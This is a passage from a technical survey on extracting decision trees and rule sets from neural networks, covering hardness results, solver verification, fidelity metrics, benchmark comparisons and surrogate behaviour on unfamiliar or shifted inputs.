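To prove that the check is this hard, Wurm turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network uses a function that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1:

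clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The network computes clip(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and clip(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". At most one of them is above zero.
2. For each clause, the network adds the values of its three parts and clips the sum. The result can reach 1 only if at least one part is above zero.
3. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1.

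The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". Any solution to the puzzle, entered as zeros and ones, produces an output of 1 and breaks the rule, and rounding any input that breaks the rule gives a solution to the puzzle. The rule therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

The same construction shows how badly sampling can fail. If a puzzle with 30 variables has a single solution, all exceptions to the rule lie in a corner that takes up less than a billionth of the cube, so the false rule would pass any realistic number of random tests.

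### Contradictions and gaps

Wurm also examines sets of rules without reference to a particular network. A set is contradictory if no network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if it permits at most one output for every input. For example, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0. They are also not exhaustive, because they allow any output at x = 2. Wurm proves that both properties are co-NP-hard to check in general.

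Contradictions are easier to find among the rules that most extraction methods produce, which each give one class and allow one interval per feature. Two such rules contradict each other exactly when their classes differ and their intervals overlap on every feature. Gaps remain hard to find because deciding whether a set of these rules covers every input is co-NP-complete, even when all features are yes/no. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the default rule ever applies. Trees avoid both problems because every input reaches exactly one leaf. Their coverage is always 100%, so it can't be used to compare them.

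Another of Wurm's theorems seems to rule out describing a network completely with rules. If a finite set of rules is exhaustive and free of contradictions, any ReLU network that obeys it must give the same output for every input. If the output varies, there is a small box of inputs where it varies and where each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Wurm adds units that shift inputs slightly within this box before the rest of the network processes them. In the box, the altered network produces only outputs that the original also produced there, so it breaks no rule, but it computes a different function.

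The theorem applies only to numerical outputs, and to rules that can restrict the output to a fixed range, such as "between 3 and 4", but can't set it equal to a formula such as 2x + 1. It doesn't apply to class labels. For the network with the diagonal boundary, the rule "if x1 + x2 > 1, then yes; otherwise no" determines the label of every input.

### What solvers can check

Wurm's results concern the hardest cases. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that such problems are not necessarily intractable in practice. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common type of problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

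To check a rule, a solver searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but violates its conclusion. It treats each ReLU as either on or off. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the solver can often discard many at once, for instance by showing that a unit stays off for every input the rule covers. If the solver rules out every combination, it has proved the rule. Otherwise it returns a counterexample. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, describe a successful check of safety properties on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network. The network had 300 units in six layers, which is tiny by current standards.

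Checks become much harder when a network acts repeatedly. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) studied a network with a single hidden unit that drives a simulated car up a hill. Proving with a solver that the car reaches the top within a given number of steps requires one copy of the network for each step. Beyond 38 steps, the proof took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours).

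### Calculating the probability of disagreement

A third option, between a sampled score and a proof of full agreement, is to calculate the exact probability that the two models disagree. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, do this by dividing the input space into regions where both models follow simple formulas and adding up the probability of the regions where they disagree. The diagonal example, where two triangles gave a disagreement of 1/4, is small enough to calculate by hand. The result is exact for the chosen distribution of inputs, but the researchers have to estimate that distribution from data, and any error in the estimate carries over to the result.

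The researchers compared a network with three hidden layers of 32 units each with a surrogate that adds the scores of eight trees. Both models had only three inputs. For each of 100 test inputs, the researchers calculated the probability that the models disagree in a small neighbourhood around it.

| Radius of neighbourhood | No disagreement | Disagreement below 10% | Disagreement above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
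| 0.01 | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 88 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 10 | 12 |

At the largest radius, full agreement therefore cannot be proved in 22 of the 100 cases, but in ten of those the models still agree on more than 90% of the neighbourhood. The computation was slow for such small models. At that radius, a neighbourhood without disagreement took 14 seconds on average, and one with more than 10% disagreement took 83 minutes, or about 50 minutes if the program stopped once disagreement passed 10%.

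Sampling is usually the better choice. If about 3,000 random tests produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a network of this size can process that many tests almost instantly. The exact calculation is worth doing when someone needs to rule out disagreement altogether.

### Trees that match the network exactly

Because a ReLU network is linear for any fixed combination of on and off units, a tree can reproduce it exactly by testing which units are on. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an equivalent tree with a linear formula in each leaf, and identifies finding and storing all the linear regions as the difficulty. For a classifier, the tree can also test which output is largest and put a class in each leaf.

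Such a tree has 100% fidelity by construction, whatever the input distribution. Its usefulness to a reader therefore depends on its size and readability, which fidelity doesn't measure. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* reports measured tree sizes for networks with ten hidden units in two layers. Ten units have 1,024 on-off combinations, but many are impossible, and the program removes them.

| Task of the network | Rules in the exact tree (average) | Conditions per rule |
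|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 10 | 10 |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 11 |
| Skin or not, from a pixel's colour | 29 | 11 |
| Forged banknotes | 46 | 11 |
| Satellite images | 81 | 9 |
| Particle collisions | 110 | 11 |
| Simulated sheepdog, collecting sheep | 232 | 9 |
| Simulated sheepdog, driving sheep | 282 | 9 |

The number of rules in the exact trees seems manageable for some tasks, but the rules are hard to read because every condition is a weighted sum of features. For the skin network, an ordinary tree gave the rule "if blue > 92 and green ≤ 157 and red > 231, then skin". The exact tree's rule for skin had eleven conditions, including −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23. The ordinary trees had more leaves, 48 on average, and a fidelity of only 92%, but a person can read their rules. The researchers resorted to drawing the exact rules as regions on a colour map.

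Larger networks can require far larger trees. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, or about a billion for 30 units. Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on tree size that grows more slowly with the width of the hidden layers, but steeply with the number of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies their limit by 16 if there are four inputs, and by about a billion if there are 30.

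Exact trees may be more useful for solvers to check than for people to read. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on the car task, and up to twice as fast on a pole-balancing task. Because the tree and the network are equivalent, an engineer can verify the tree and keep running the network.

An approximate tree offers no such guarantee. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe an earlier experiment in which researchers extracted a tree from a network that plays the video game Pong and verified properties of the tree within seconds. Those proofs would apply to a system that runs the tree, but they extend to the network only on inputs where the two agree.

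Fidelity limits how often the network can break a rule proved for the tree. If the tree never makes a forbidden decision, every forbidden decision by the network is a disagreement with the tree, so at 98% fidelity the network makes one on at most 2% of inputs. But if 2% of a lender's applicants have a debt above 10, the tree may provably refuse all of them while the network, at the same fidelity, grants them all a loan. Counterexamples are easier to transfer than proofs. If a solver finds an applicant for whom the tree breaks a rule, a single query to the network shows whether the network breaks it too.

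## Agreement and size measured on benchmark data

Most published fidelity figures come from experiments in which researchers train a network on part of a public data set, extract a surrogate, and count how often the two agree on the held-out part. They also measure the surrogate's size by counting its rules, leaves or conditions. This method has changed little since the 1990s, but its details vary so much between papers that their figures are seldom directly comparable.

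### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built TREPAN to fix a weakness of ordinary tree learning. Each test in a tree divides the training examples, so the learner has few left when it chooses the tests near the bottom. TREPAN grows its tree with extra examples labelled by the network, which can label as many as needed.

1. The network labels the training examples, and its outputs replace the correct labels.
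2. The program picks the leaf where growth could raise fidelity most. It multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach this leaf, the program generates more that satisfy every test on the path to it. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data.
4. It finds the best single-feature test and tries to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test.
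5. It stops when nearly all examples at each leaf have the same output, or when the tree has 15 tests.

Drawing features separately ignores their correlations, so some queries may be impossible records, like those Burger found in noisy census data. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real held-out examples, so such records could affect the tree but not the examples used to test it. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the correct labels.

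| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests (C4.5, TREPAN) | Conditions (C4.5, TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5, 11.8 | 17.5, 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2, 9.2 | 11.2, 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155, 10 | 155, 36 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1, 11.2 | 20.1, 20.8 |

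The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters could be due to chance. Whether they were also smaller depends on whether size is measured in tests or conditions. On promoters, TREPAN's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's but twice as many conditions, because one M-of-N test can list several conditions.

Craven and Shavlik did not measure how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, so the fidelity column lacks a baseline. The accuracies do put an upper limit on that agreement, because two models must disagree on at least as many inputs as their accuracies differ by. On heart disease, C4.5's trees can have agreed with the networks on at most 86.5% of cases, so TREPAN's 94.1% is a real gain. On the other three tasks, the limit for C4.5 is between 93.8% and 97.0%, which is above TREPAN's fidelity each time, so trees trained without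 the networks might have agreed with them as often as TREPAN's did.

### Active sampling and the F1 score

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, refined how the extra examples are generated. They modeled the training data as a mixture of clusters, which preserves some of the correlation between features, and sampled directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on a path. The older born-again trees method generates inputs freely and discards those that fail the conditions, so few remain deep in the tree.

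The new trees scored higher than those from CART, another standard tree learner, on all twelve problems in the comparison. Among classification networks, the gap was widest on dermatology records, where the new trees scored 0.997 and CART's scored 0.964. The scores were 0.956 and 0.949 on breast cancer, and 0.842 and 0.820 on prostate cancer.

These are F1 scores against the network's outputs, not shares of agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the surrogate's yes outputs the network shares, and how many of the network's yes outputs the surrogate finds. If both models output yes at the same rate q and disagree on a share d of inputs, then

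F1 = 1 − d / (2q)

At q = 50%, F1 equals fidelity. At q = 20%, F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.964 would correspond to fidelities of 99.9% and 98.6%. In a data set of 366 patients, the difference between the two fidelities is a few test cases at either value of q.

When positive predictions are rare, a surrogate can have high fidelity but a low F1 score. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, extracted small trees from logistic regression models with thousands of features. One model identified news posts about atheism, which made up about 4% of the total. The tree's fidelity was 96.4%, but its F1 score was 32.7%. For a model that predicted which Flickr pictures would be popular, fidelity was 63.2% and F1 was below 1%. That tree predicted that almost no pictures would be popular, and predicting that none would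 be popular would also have given a fidelity of about 63%.

### Rule sets from 2025 and 2026

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed layer before the network to round each feature to one of a limited number of levels. The network's output can then change only at known thresholds, which serve as the possible rule conditions. Fidex builds a rule from one training example by repeatedly adding the condition that most raises the rule's precision, aiming for 100% on the training data. FidexGlo does this for every training example, then selects the rules with the widest coverage until together they cover the whole training set.

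| Task | Model explained | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 25 small networks | 99.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Breast cancer | 25 small networks | 99.4% | 14 | 2.2 |
| Radar signals | 25 small networks | 97.8% | 21 | 2.3 |
| Cracks in buildings | Image network | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 96.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | Image network | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |

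A person could read the whole rule set for the small tables. For the digits, there is about one rule for every ten training images, and each condition tests the brightness of a single pixel. Bologna and colleagues concede that reading thousands of rules takes a long time, but note that one can still look up the rules that apply to a given image. The agreement figure for faces also needs a baseline. About three quarters of the test faces are unhappy and the network is 90.8% accurate, so a surrogate that always predicted "unhappy" would agree with the network on at least 66% of the test faces.

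Two conventions make these scores hard to interpret. First, when the rules that apply to an input give different classes, the program keeps only those that give the network's class. One matching rule is then enough for agreement, although a reader with only the rules could not resolve the conflict this way. Second, inputs that no rule covers presumably do not count as disagreements. In one extreme setting on the radar task, with a forest of decision trees as the model, the rules covered only 40.9% of test cases, yet Bologna and colleagues describe them as still faithful. Fidelity could not have exceeded 40.9% if uncovered cases had counted as disagreements.

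*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, using a network that labels the nodes of a graph. In Cora, a standard test, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the links are citations. The network predicts a paper's subject from its words and those of papers up to two citations away. It is unusually simple because it only adds up weighted evidence from the words. Cavalcante and Rocha's method reached a fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules, while an earlier method, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6% with 318. Both methods used trees with at most 12 successive tests. The ten broadest rules from Cavalcante and Rocha's method covered 80% of the papers, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN.

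These rules do better on both fidelity and size, but their conditions already carry information about the output that the rules are meant to predict. For each paper, the program first finds a minimal set of words that is enough to fix the network's prediction, whichever of the other words are removed. Each condition then tests whether a given word, at a given distance from the paper, belongs to this set. A word stays in the set only if it favours the predicted class over at least one rival, and nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first. LogicXGNN's conditions do not contain this information, and its developers designed it for classifying whole graphs and only sketched a version for nodes. It is therefore unclear how much of the 12-point gap reflects better rules.

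### Accuracy reported as fidelity

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, turn a network into a logic program, layer by layer, and report that its rules have high fidelity. They define fidelity as a percentage relating the rules' accuracy to the network's, and they judge it from a plot of the two accuracies, where points near the diagonal indicate a close match. They don't count the cases in which the rules and the network agree.

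But two models that are each 94% accurate lie on the diagonal even if they make different mistakes and disagree on 12% of inputs. With two classes, the accuracies give only a range for fidelity.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label depends on two features | 96.3% | 94.0% | 90.3–97.7% |
| Label depends on three features | 91.9% | 83.4% | 75.3–91.5% |

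The method also makes the rules likely to disagree with the network in some cases. It fits the rules for the hidden layers to the network's activations, but it fits the final rules, which give the class, to the correct labels instead of the network's outputs. Where the network is wrong, the final rules are therefore trained to give a different answer. Trieu and Son could easily have measured the true fidelity by comparing the two models' answers, which they had for the same test cases.

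### Why figures from different papers do not line up

Two results on breast cancer data cannot show which method is better, because the measures, the number of networks explained and the datasets all differ. Bastani and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.956 for a tree that explains one network, trained on a table of 569 cases and 32 features. Bologna and colleagues report 99.4% agreement for rules that explain 25 networks together, trained on a different table of 683 cases and 9 features.

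Discretisation, the conversion of continuous features into ranges, can decide a comparison even within one paper. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with rule lists and rule sets on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The rule lists and rule sets could not handle continuous features, so they used 28 yes/no features in place of the original four. The trees performed much better, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that the conversion was the reason. Size limits also differ between studies. TREPAN stopped at 15 tests, Ramon and colleagues allowed up to 32 leaves, and FidexGlo allowed thousands of rules.

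Some comparisons mix training and test data. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots a new method called FLEX against surrogate trees and linear models on five data sets. The FLEX curve shows agreement on the examples used to fit it, while the other curves show agreement on new examples. The paper discloses this but still ranks the methods on one chart.

Tuning on the test data has a similar effect. If twenty settings of an extraction program each have a true fidelity of 95% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 97.5% on 200 test inputs by luck alone. Ramon and colleagues avoid this by choosing tree depth on a separate validation set. Trieu and Son tried up to 120 network configurations and reported only the best few, apparently chosen by the same cross-validated accuracy they reported.

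### Fidelity as a curve against size

A single fidelity figure also doesn't show how fidelity changes with the size of the tree. *ReasonX* (2026) gives 92.1% for a tree fitted to an ensemble of trees and adds that a deeper tree would score higher but produce more complex rules. Before choosing a tree, a reader would need to know how much higher the score would be and how much more complex the rules would become.

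*AtomEx* (2026) compares three readable models of networks that classify images: a scorecard that adds whole-number points, a conventional scoring system and a decision tree. The conditions in all three test the size of areas in an image. The table gives each model's fidelity on test images, with each class weighted equally.

| Conditions | Scorecard | Scoring system | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.98% | 97.73% | 97.61% |
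| 2 | 98.12% | 98.03% | 98.43% |
| 3 | 98.67% | 98.56% | 98.52% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 98.65% | 98.18% |
| 5 | 98.82% | 98.94% | 98.22% |
| 6 | 98.95% | 99.11% | 98.26% |

Each of the three scores highest at some size. The tree does best with three conditions, which suggests that the tests added after that fit chance patterns in the training sample. Most of the gaps between the three are under half a point, so a reader might reasonably choose by format instead.

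Without curves, ranking methods by fidelity can largely amount to ranking them by size. *RCProb* (2026) compares five methods for extracting rules from tree ensembles on 23 data sets. For gradient-boosted ensembles, the method with the fewest rules almost always had the lowest fidelity, and the method with the highest fidelity tended to have the most rules.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement changed with the number of variables in a rule, using language models trained to sort texts, for example into spam and not spam. Their variables are words that a decoding method reads off the model's internal states, so "worse" can be active for a text that doesn't contain it. Averaged over six tasks with two classes, rules with one variable matched 76.7% of the model's outputs, rules with two matched 81.1%, and rules with 16 matched 88.8%. Always giving the more common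 output would have matched between 50% and 57%, depending on the task. On the five tasks that allowed a comparison, rules with 32 words from the text itself matched 74.6% of outputs, while rules with one internal variable matched 80.4%.

In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the rule's weights to the correct labels instead of the model's outputs. Fidelity was practically unchanged at 88.7%. On the 281 test texts that the model got wrong, the original rules agreed with the model 66.2% of the time and the refitted ones 63.7%. Fitting the weights to the model's outputs therefore added very little, although those outputs had already guided the choice of variables. A fidelity curve needs a second curve beside it, for surrogates of the same sizes fitted entirely to correct labels, to show how much of the agreement comes from the task alone.

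Counting a rule's variables also leaves out whatever computes them. Gao and colleagues later used a separate text model, with 33 million parameters, to predict the variables directly from the text. The rule stayed the same, but fidelity rose to 91.1% because of the text model, which nobody can read. Fidelity rose further, to 93.3%, when the text model also learned from the original model's outputs, but the decisions then matched those of the original rule slightly less often, 87.9% of the time instead of 88.2%.

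A curve shows only what one program found at each size, and a better surrogate of the same size may exist. Vidal and Ferry suggest using solvers that find the best tree or rule list under a size limit, with the network's outputs as labels. Gao and colleagues could try every combination for pairs of variables, and the best pairs reached 82.1%, only one point more than their fast method.

### Different surrogates with the same score

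Repeating an extraction shows how much of a surrogate depends on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest of decision trees, which predicted diabetes risk, and compared them position by position. Two nodes matched only if they tested the same feature at the same threshold, which is a strict measure because even a slightly different threshold counts as a mismatch. With 2,000 samples per test, 52% of nodes matched on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, 67% matched, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

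More samples would help, and Bastani and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples their trees converge to a single tree. But their procedure picks the best next test at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Another procedure could converge to a different tree with the same fidelity. Repeatability can even be trivial, as with Fidex, which always returns the same rule for the same data if it considers the features in a fixed order.

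Ramon and colleagues measure stability by the features that trees use. They extract a tree from each of ten resampled training sets and, for each pair of trees, divide the number of features in both by the number in either. For a model that predicted users' gender from the films they had watched, trees that tested individual films shared 8.5% of their features. Trees that instead tested ten groups of films shared 75%, and fidelity rose from 75.5% to 78.9%. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since two trees that each picked seven of the ten groups at random would share about 55%. Across data sets, using more groups tended to raise fidelity at first but lower stability, so tuning for fidelity alone may produce a tree that another sample would not reproduce.

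Two trees can also differ in structure and still compute the same function. For example, a tree that outputs yes only when both A and B hold can test either A or B first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, note that a common measure of feature importance gives different results for these two trees, although the order is arbitrary. A reader may likewise assume that the feature tested first is more important. McTavish and colleagues address this by rewriting each tree as a minimal set of rules, which is identical for all trees that compute the same function.

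They then counted how many small trees come close to the best score on a data set, where the score combines errors with a penalty for each leaf.

| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Different functions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest after release from prison | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Accepting a coupon | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Most of the trees looked different from one another but duplicated another tree's function, though thousands of distinct functions remained on some data sets. McTavish and colleagues fitted these trees to correct labels, not to a network, but the same search would work with a network's outputs as the labels. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) recover almost all near-optimal trees with far less time and memory than earlier programs.

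Two trees that each have 98% fidelity can disagree with each other on at most 4% of inputs from the same distribution. The benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes them, even if one splits a lender's applicants by debt and the other by missed payments. A search for near-optimal trees could list the features that appear in all of them and those that appear in only some, which would at least show readers which conclusions depend on the choice of tree.

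## Agreement on inputs unlike the training data

Benchmark studies usually draw their test examples from the same source as the training data. People may also need a surrogate for inputs unlike that data, for instance when a lender moves into a poorer region or a hospital replaces its scanners. The surrogate's agreement with the network can drop sharply on such inputs. In the unit-square example, a rule that ignored one of the two features matched the network on all the available data but on only 75% of the whole square.

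Trees have particular difficulty matching a network far from the training data. A ReLU network has a finite number of on-off combinations, so along any straight line leading away from the data, its units eventually stop switching and each output changes at a constant rate. An ordinary tree's output stops changing once the line has crossed the tree's last threshold. If the output is a quantity such as a price, the gap between the two models usually grows without limit. If the output is a class, each model eventually predicts a single class, so beyond some point they either always agree or always disagree.

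Researchers test a surrogate on unfamiliar inputs by holding back a region of the data, generating new inputs, searching near the decision boundary, or shifting the data in a chosen way.

### Held-out regions

Researchers can hold back some records from training, such as those with the highest and lowest incomes, and test on them. These records are real and have correct labels, so both fidelity and accuracy can be measured. The test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input found in the data set.

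Eshbaugh ran such a test on California house prices, with a linear formula rather than a tree as the surrogate. Both the network and the surrogate were trained only on the middle 80% of the data by income. On unseen homes from that range, the R² between surrogate and network was about 0.65. It was nearly the same for the top 10% of incomes but fell to 0.289 for the bottom 10%.

Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes. That may be right, but R² can also fall because the network's outputs vary less, since it divides the squared disagreement by their variance. At an R² of 0.65, the squared disagreement is 35% of the variance. If the variance halved and the disagreement stayed the same, R² would drop to 0.30. The surrogate may therefore have tracked the network about as closely as before, in a group whose predicted prices vary less. Reporting the squared disagreement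 itself would show whether it did.

At high incomes, the surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², hardly changed, but the network became less accurate than the surrogate at predicting actual prices. In the middle range, the typical error was 0.72 for the surrogate and 0.52 for the network. In the top tenth, it was 0.84 for the surrogate and 0.93 for the network. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore have missed this reversal.

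Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) found in *NeuroRule* that a rule set can also outperform its network outside the training range. Their program evolves rule sets over 200 generations, favouring those that best match the network's outputs. Using three medical data sets, they trained on records whose values all lay in the middle of the distribution and tested on the tails, where at least one value was extreme. The rules scored higher than the network in the tails in seven of nine comparisons.

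That score must be accuracy against the correct labels, because the network itself scores as low as 69.2%, and it would score 100% if the score measured agreement with the network. Kodavanti and colleagues select the rules for fidelity but report only their accuracy. Since each task has two classes, the accuracies of the rules and the network give a range for fidelity. The table uses the experiments in which the middle region held 80% of the data.

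| Data set and region | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tails | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8–85.0% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 90.0% | 78.8–98.8% |
| Heart disease, tails | 77.7% | 82.9% | 60.6–94.8% |
| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9–97.1% |
| Diabetes, tails | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2–99.2% |

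On the breast cancer data, the network made no errors in the middle region, so the rules' accuracy there is also their fidelity. Their fidelity must have been at least 9.7 points lower in the tails. At least 62% of the network's errors there were missing from the rules, so a doctor who read the rules to learn where the network fails on unusual tumours would miss most of the failures.

Kodavanti and colleagues also ran a version that favors shorter rule sets. On the same breast cancer data, it cut the average rule set from 39 conditions to 1.5. Fidelity in the middle region stayed at 94.7%, while its upper limit in the tails fell from 85.0% to 83.4%.

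A network can be more accurate on inputs outside the training range than on those within it. When the middle region held 95% of the breast cancer data, the network was right on 92.5% of cases inside it and 98.7% of those outside, perhaps because extreme measurements make a tumour easier to classify.

### Generated inputs

Researchers can also fill gaps in a data set by generating new inputs and labelling them with the network. The simplest method draws each feature at random from its whole range. This produces images that look like television static for a network that classifies photographs, and many combinations of features that no real patient would have for a table of patients.

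A surrogate might agree with the network on all of these inputs, perhaps because the network gives all static the same label, or it might disagree on most of them. Either result is weak evidence of how often the two agree on photographs or patients. Uniform random inputs are a sensible test only if real inputs could come from anywhere in the input space, for example because an attacker chooses them or a sensor fails.

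Fitting a surrogate to such inputs can also make it less accurate on real data. In a further experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were no longer available and evolved rules from uniform random inputs labelled by the network. On real data from the middle region, these rules were less accurate than the earlier ones in all nine comparisons, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points. In the one case where accuracy equals fidelity, fidelity fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network's boundaries are poor where it had little training data, and that the rules copied them. A short rule set also has few conditions, so any that describe regions without patients leave fewer for the regions with patients. TREPAN is less prone to this problem because its generated queries follow each feature's observed distribution.

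The choice of generated inputs can also change what a surrogate appears to explain. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a forest of decision trees trained on census records, then measured the squared disagreement between the surrogates and the forest on nearby real records.

| Inputs used to fit the surrogate | Mean squared disagreement | Most influential feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby real records | 0.0064 | – |
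| A second sample of the same records | 0.0064 | 8% |
| The same records with all features shuffled | 0.0066 | 20% |
| Inputs generated by LIME | 0.0172 | 90% |

LIME, a widely used program for explaining single predictions, generates inputs from the statistics of the whole training set, so they can lie far from the record being explained. Surrogates fitted to these inputs agreed less with the forest and usually had a different most influential feature. Burger does not attribute this to a single cause, because LIME's inputs differ from the others in several ways. Shuffling the features, which broke the correlations between them, barely affected agreement but changed the most influential feature in one case in five.

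### Inputs near the decision boundary

The decision boundary is where a small change to an input flips the network's output, so it matters most to someone who wants to know how to get a different decision. Researchers can find boundary points without real data by taking two inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halving the distance between them. Testing the surrogate near these points shows how precisely it places the boundary. Even a good surrogate will score low on this test, so the score doesn't estimate its fidelity in ordinary use.

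Burger's 50 local surrogates had much lower skill close to the explained input than overall, which shows how an average can hide poor performance there. The table gives the squared difference between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of evaluation samples | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
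| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 |

A squared disagreement of 0.109 corresponds to a typical gap of 33 percentage points in probability. The overall figure is half as large. The near region's share of the samples depends on the sampling, not the network. Burger added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of two features, which puts a share of 1 − exp(−r²/2) within distance r of the centre. For r = 0.3, that share is 4.4%. With ten features, the same method would put fewer than two samples in a billion within that distance, so the score would almost never reflect the input the surrogate is meant to explain.

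All 50 explained inputs lay on the boundary, where the network's probability was close to 50%. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being near the explained input from the effect of being near the boundary. Explaining some inputs far from the boundary would have separated the two effects.

### Deliberate shifts

A test with a deliberate shift compares two populations that differ in a known way, such as last year's loan applicants and this year's. It can show whether a surrogate accounts for a change in the network's behaviour, which a single fidelity score cannot show.

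Suppose a lender's network approves more applicants this year. Some of the rise may come from more applicants reaching leaves of the surrogate tree where approval is common. The rest comes from changes in the network's average output within leaves, which means that the tree has grouped together applicants whom the network treats differently. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) report this second, unexplained part as a percentage of the total change. They first applied the measure to a forest of 100 trees that classifies breast tumours, comparing cases from January 1989 with later ones. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on which tree they used to explain the forest. For neural networks, they grow a surrogate tree to keep this share small. This requires data from both populations being compared, so the result is little evidence of how well the tree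 would explain a change involving a third population.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used artificial languages to control the shift more tightly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of correctly matched brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the next closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

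The second of the network's two layers does this by attention. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and the network gives most weight to earlier positions whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified only this step, in three ways:

- Projection keeps the few directions in which queries and keys vary most and discards the rest.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
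- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best match.

The first two depend on data, for which the researchers used 1,000 training sequences. The third does not.

The results are simplified networks, not trees or rule sets, but clustering comes close to rule extraction. Once every query and key belongs to one of, say, 16 groups, a reader can describe attention with rules such as "from a position in group 3, attend to positions in group 7". Researchers have long extracted rules from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, by grouping their internal states in a similar way. But here the conditions refer to internal states and the rest of the network stays in place, so nobody could apply the rules by hand.

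On familiar bracket patterns, a projection onto four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the network's predictions. On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified networks tended to pick a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, such as two. They still distinguished odd from even depths, which is enough for many short sequences, but had lost some of the information about exact depth.

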